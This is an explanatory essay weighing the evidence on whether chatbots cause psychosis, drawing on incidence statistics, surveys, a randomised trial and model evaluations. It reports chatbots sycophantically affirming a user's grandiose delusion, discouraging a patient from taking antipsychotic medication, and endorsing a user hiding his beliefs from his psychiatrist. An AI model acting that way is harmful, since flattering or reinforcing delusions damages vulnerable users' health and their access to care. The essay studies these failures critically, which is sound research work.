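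A user's illness can shape the chats and get worse because of them. *Technological folie à deux* describes this feedback loop and takes its name from the psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion. Stephan Taylor, a psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, explains in Gavin's *AI and psychosis* that such shared delusions often end only when someone separates the second person from the first. This suggests testing whether the user improves without the chatbot. But a hospital usually takes the chatbot away in the same week that it provides antipsychotic medication and sleep, so the recovery doesn't show which of them helped.

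A chatbot can also worsen an illness it did not start. The man who refused olanzapine after ChatGPT discouraged him from taking it probably had mania caused by drugs. If he would otherwise have accepted the medicine, the chat still harmed him.

### How many cases coincidence would produce

*International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) combined studies of how often adults develop a psychotic disorder for the first time. The average was 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.0 to 31.7. If we round this down to 25, a billion chatbot users would have about 250,000 first episodes a year, or 4,800 a week, even if chatbots had no effect on anyone's mental health.

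The real number could be quite different, because rates vary greatly between places and first episodes are disproportionately common among young adults. Of the 2,460 people with a first episode in *The Role of Social Deprivation and Cannabis Use in Explaining Variation*, 62% were younger than 35. If chatbot users are younger than the general population, we should expect more than 4,800 cases a week.

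Coincidence could account for many cases that look suspicious. If 1% of users are in a period of long, intense chats at any given time, and their risk is average, about 2,500 people a year would have a first episode during such a period by chance. The support group's reports, the Danish and Vanderbilt patients and the coordinated California lawsuits add up to fewer than 300 cases.

Chatbots may still have caused some of those cases. The calculation gives the number of first episodes to expect if chatbots have no effect, and nobody has counted how many actually occur among users. If chatbots raised everyone's risk by 10%, the total would be 5,280 a week instead of 4,800. The 480 extra patients would be spread over thousands of hospitals and would look much like the other patients.

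OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% of users a week can't serve as the missing count, because it isn't limited to new illnesses. At a billion users, it comes to 700,000 people a week, about 150 times the expected number of first episodes.

### Would they have broken down anyway?

Some people accept that the cases are real but argue that the chatbot made no difference. Their argument works only if the people affected were already vulnerable, vulnerable people eventually become psychotic whatever happens to them, and an inevitable illness does no extra harm by starting earlier.

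There is decent evidence that many of those affected were already vulnerable. At Vanderbilt, 25 of the 28 patients with AI psychosis had previously taken psychiatric medication. But vulnerability is far more common than psychotic illness. According to the meta-analysis *Incidence and persistence of psychotic experiences in the general population*, about 2% of people a year report a first psychotic experience, such as a hallucination. That is roughly 90 times the rate of new psychotic disorders, and the experiences persist in only 31% of cases.

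The claim that vulnerable people are bound to become ill is therefore doubtful, and evidence from drug users also counts against it. *Predictors of conversion to psychosis and mortality in first-episode substance-induced psychosis* followed South Koreans whose first psychosis came after substance use. Within 15 years, an estimated 33% had developed a psychotic disorder that was not substance-induced. If everyone in the study had been bound to develop such a disorder anyway, we would expect a much higher share. However, treatment may have protected some people, and other cases may be missing from the registers.

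The opposing claim is that triggers matter. Taylor says that psychosis often begins when a vulnerable person takes a strong drug, goes through a breakup or loses someone, and that a chatbot which reinforces negative thoughts could be a new kind of trigger. He had not yet treated such a patient. The evidence is much better for drugs than for life events, because nearly everyone has had a bad month that their family can point to afterwards. The meta-analysis links cannabis to new psychotic experiences, but some people may have started using it because they already felt unwell. And if a breakup would have been enough to make Nora ill, avoiding a trigger this spring might only have delayed her illness until her next breakup.

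The premise about timing is the weakest, because a woman who becomes ill at 40 instead of 34 has six more healthy years. Gavin also notes that people do better the sooner they get specialised care, so a chatbot that persuades someone to hide symptoms from a doctor can do lasting damage even if the illness was inevitable. The "anyway" argument may be right that some individuals would have become ill without the chatbot, but the chats might still have made their illness worse.

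### Cases after GPT-4o

Bergson and colleagues report that 24 of their 28 AI psychosis interactions entered the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The search covered about 17 months before the release and 23 months after it, so the monthly rate was about 4.5 times as high after the release. We would expect this increase if GPT-4o was more dangerous than earlier models.

We would also expect this if patients' chatbot use had grown 4.5-fold while each user's risk stayed the same. ChatGPT went from 500 million weekly users to more than 900 million between April 2025 and February 2026 alone, and clinicians were learning to ask about it. ChatGPT was the documented product in only 15 of the 28 cases. The release date is also a poor dividing line for testing sycophancy, because the markedly sycophantic update came 11 months later. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their design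 cannot establish causation.

### Who uses chatbots most

*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports a July 2025 survey of Americans aged 18 to 25, conducted through an online platform that pays research participants. Buck and Maheux used a standard questionnaire about early symptoms of psychosis to divide 846 users of generative AI into 241 at elevated risk and 605 at low risk. A high score on the questionnaire is a reason for a clinical assessment, not a diagnosis.

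| Answer | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a chatbot several times a day | 22% | 10% |
| Sees AI as a therapist | 46% | 22% |
| AI can reveal that I am special, unique or powerful | 28% | 9% |
| AI has shown me how others try to control my actions | 25% | 6% |
| AI gives me facts about how others are working to harm me | 17% | 3% |

People at elevated risk were no more likely to have tried generative AI, but those who used it tended to use it more often. The survey is good evidence that people with early symptoms discuss them with chatbots. It can't show whether the chatbots made the symptoms worse, because Buck and Maheux asked about everything at the same time. The questions also overlap. Someone who believes that others control their actions will probably score high on the risk questionnaire and agree that AI has shown them this, whatever the chatbot wrote.

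The results also show why comparing heavy users with everyone else is misleading. Among those who used AI several times a day, 47% were at elevated risk, compared with 26% of the rest. Heavy users would therefore probably have more psychosis even if chatbots were harmless. The same problem affects research on dependence. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a large study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI.

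### A trial of ordinary use

A randomised trial avoids this problem because it assigns people to conditions by chance. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the 28-day trial that accompanied OpenAI's study of emotional use. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss set personal topics, set impersonal topics or anything they liked.

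People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels of each. But the researchers did not randomise how much people used the chatbot, so someone having a lonely month may have talked to it for longer.

The comparisons between randomised groups provide stronger evidence, and their results were less alarming. Users of either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, although the advantage faded with heavy use. People given personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. These comparisons aren't purely randomised, because Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent, which depended on the assigned group. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day and users of the expressive voice 6.2.

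The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, but the season could explain that.

The trial provides almost no evidence about psychosis, which the researchers did not measure. At the background rate, we would expect about one first episode of psychosis in every 50 trials of this size and length. The trial's heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, while Eugene Torres spent up to 16 hours a day in his chat.

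### Tests on models

It would be unethical to try to make people delusional with a chatbot, but researchers can test how a chatbot replies to delusional messages. For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (Shen, Hamati and colleagues, 2026), researchers wrote 79 messages that a person with psychosis might send and 79 similar ones without psychotic content. In August 2025, they sent each message once to each of three versions of ChatGPT, and clinicians rated the replies without knowing which version had produced them.

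Gratzer, a psychiatrist who summarised the study, quotes an exchange in which a user says that a cosmic council has appointed him to guide humanity and asks what his priorities should be. ChatGPT calls this an "incredible—and profound—calling" and gives him a list of priorities.

Press reports gave two figures for the free version, 26 and 43. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) used 43. That figure comes from the free version's replies alone, while the 26 comes from a statistical model of all three versions. Both are odds ratios, which exaggerate the difference if people read them as "times more likely". If 3% of replies to ordinary messages were less than fully appropriate, an odds ratio of 43 would mean about 57% for psychotic messages, which is 19 times as many. GPT-5 Auto, then the default for paying users, did better, with an odds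 ratio of about 9.

A single message can't show what happens in a long chat. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) had a researcher chat with an earlier ChatGPT model for 116 turns as "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a simulation. They then sent five models a new message from Lee, preceded by none of that chat, its first 50 turns or all of it, and scored the replies for risky behaviour from 0 to 3.

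GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 with partial history and 2.12 with the full history. In one reply with partial history, it endorsed the user hiding his beliefs from his psychiatrist. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro also had high overall risk scores. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant averaged 0.26 and 0.12, and intervened more as the history grew.

Because every model got the same history, the differences must come from the models, not their users. But the study had only one invented user and, for most combinations of model, history and message, only one reply. The raters didn't know which model they were scoring, but they knew how much history it had received. The study tested the original 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the later sycophantic update might have done worse.

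*Lost in Delusion* (2026) separates the effect of delusional content from that of distress by comparing matched conversations in which the user grows more distressed, with and without a delusion. Every model's failure rate stayed below 6% in the conversations without a delusion. Adding the delusion split the models into a safer and a less safe group, and some smaller open-source models almost stopped intervening. A company that tests its chatbot only on distressed users who aren't delusional could therefore miss these failures.

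These experiments show that a user's delusions can cause some chatbots to give worse replies. They had no human participants, so they can't show that worse replies make people more ill. That effect is plausible, since a doctor who answered patients this way would alarm colleagues, but its size is unknown.

### The October 2026 headline

In October 2026, Futurism wrote that chatbots "Appear to Be Causing Serious Psychological Harms" (Dupré, 2026, *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*). The article covers a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* (article e99354) by researchers at Northeastern University London and King's College London. The researchers link extensive, emotional use of chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms, harmful advice and suicidal acts. They also list possible benefits, such as short-term relief from loneliness.

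Dupré describes the paper as "drawing on existing research", so the headline's "New Research Finds" suggests more than the paper offers. A review can collect scattered reports and show which harms recur, but its evidence of cause is no stronger than that of the studies it draws on. For psychosis, those have mostly been case reports, record searches, surveys and model tests. The body of the article says only that chatbot use "can be linked" to severe outcomes, which fits the evidence much better than "causing".

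### Designs that could settle more

**Chat logs linked to health records** would let researchers compare each patient's weeks of heavy chatbot use with the same patient's other weeks. Suppose 400 people each have a first episode in a year that includes 10 weeks of heavy use. If the use made no difference, about 77 episodes would begin in heavy weeks. If 150 did, the weekly risk would be about 2.5 times as high in those weeks as in the others. Family history and childhood can't explain the difference, because they are the same all year.

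Early symptoms could still explain a rise in chatbot use before an episode, so researchers should also check whether web searches or late-night video viewing rose. If those rose just as sharply, heavy chatbot use would look more like a symptom than a cause.

The study of donated logs did not compare heavy users who were harmed with heavy users who were not. Even if researchers match people on hours of use, psychiatric history and sleep, deluded users write different messages and so get different replies. But chatbots don't always answer the same message the same way. If users send similar first messages about being watched, and some happen to get a sceptical answer while others get an encouraging one, comparing how the two groups fare later is much closer to an experiment.

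**Staggered model releases** can act as natural experiments. If a company releases a new model in some countries in March and others in June, researchers can compare how psychiatric admissions change in the two groups between those dates. However, people who don't use the chatbot dilute any effect. A region of 10 million people would have about 625 first episodes in three months. If 30% of them used the chatbot and the new model raised users' risk by 10%, there would be about 19 extra cases, less than the usual random variation of about 25. Researchers would need roughly 20 such regions in each group for the difference to begin to stand out.

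Changing a model can also cause distress. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when an AI companion's personality changes. A rise in distress after an update might therefore come from losing the old model, even if the new one is safer.

Companies could get the clearest answer from the A/B tests they already run, because those assign models at random. A company would need about 94,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of first episodes, and about 6.6 million in each to detect a 10% rise. OpenAI has enough users for either test but lacks their health outcomes, which it could obtain only with consent and probably only for a small fraction of them. Tests of more common outcomes, such as lost sleep or how firmly someone holds a belief, would need far fewer people.

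### Estimating missed cases from overlapping lists

None of these designs counts the cases that nobody has recorded. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists do the same with lists of patients. If one list has A people, another has B, and M people are on both, the estimated total is:

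total = A × B / M

Suppose a hospital finds 60 cases in a region and a support group finds 40, with eight people on both lists. The hospital has found eight of the support group's 40, or 20%. If it has also found 20% of all cases in the region, there are 300 in total. The two lists contain 92 different people, so 208 cases would be on neither.

The method works only if being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. If the hospital hands its patients the support group's leaflet, the overlap might be 24 instead of eight, and the estimate would fall to 100. The region would seem to have found most of its cases, when in fact it had missed three-quarters. If people who distrust doctors go to the support group instead, the overlap might be only two, and the estimate would rise to 1,200.

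Existing lists of chatbot cases fail this condition badly, because the support group and journalists passed some of their own cases to the study of donated logs. The lists also cover different countries and periods and use different definitions of harm. A health service and an independent helpline could produce more suitable lists if they covered the same region, used one definition and matched names through a trusted third party. With a third list, researchers could estimate some of the dependence between the first two. They would still miss people who had no chance of appearing on any list, such as a man who becomes deluded, recovers at home and never tells anyone about the chats.
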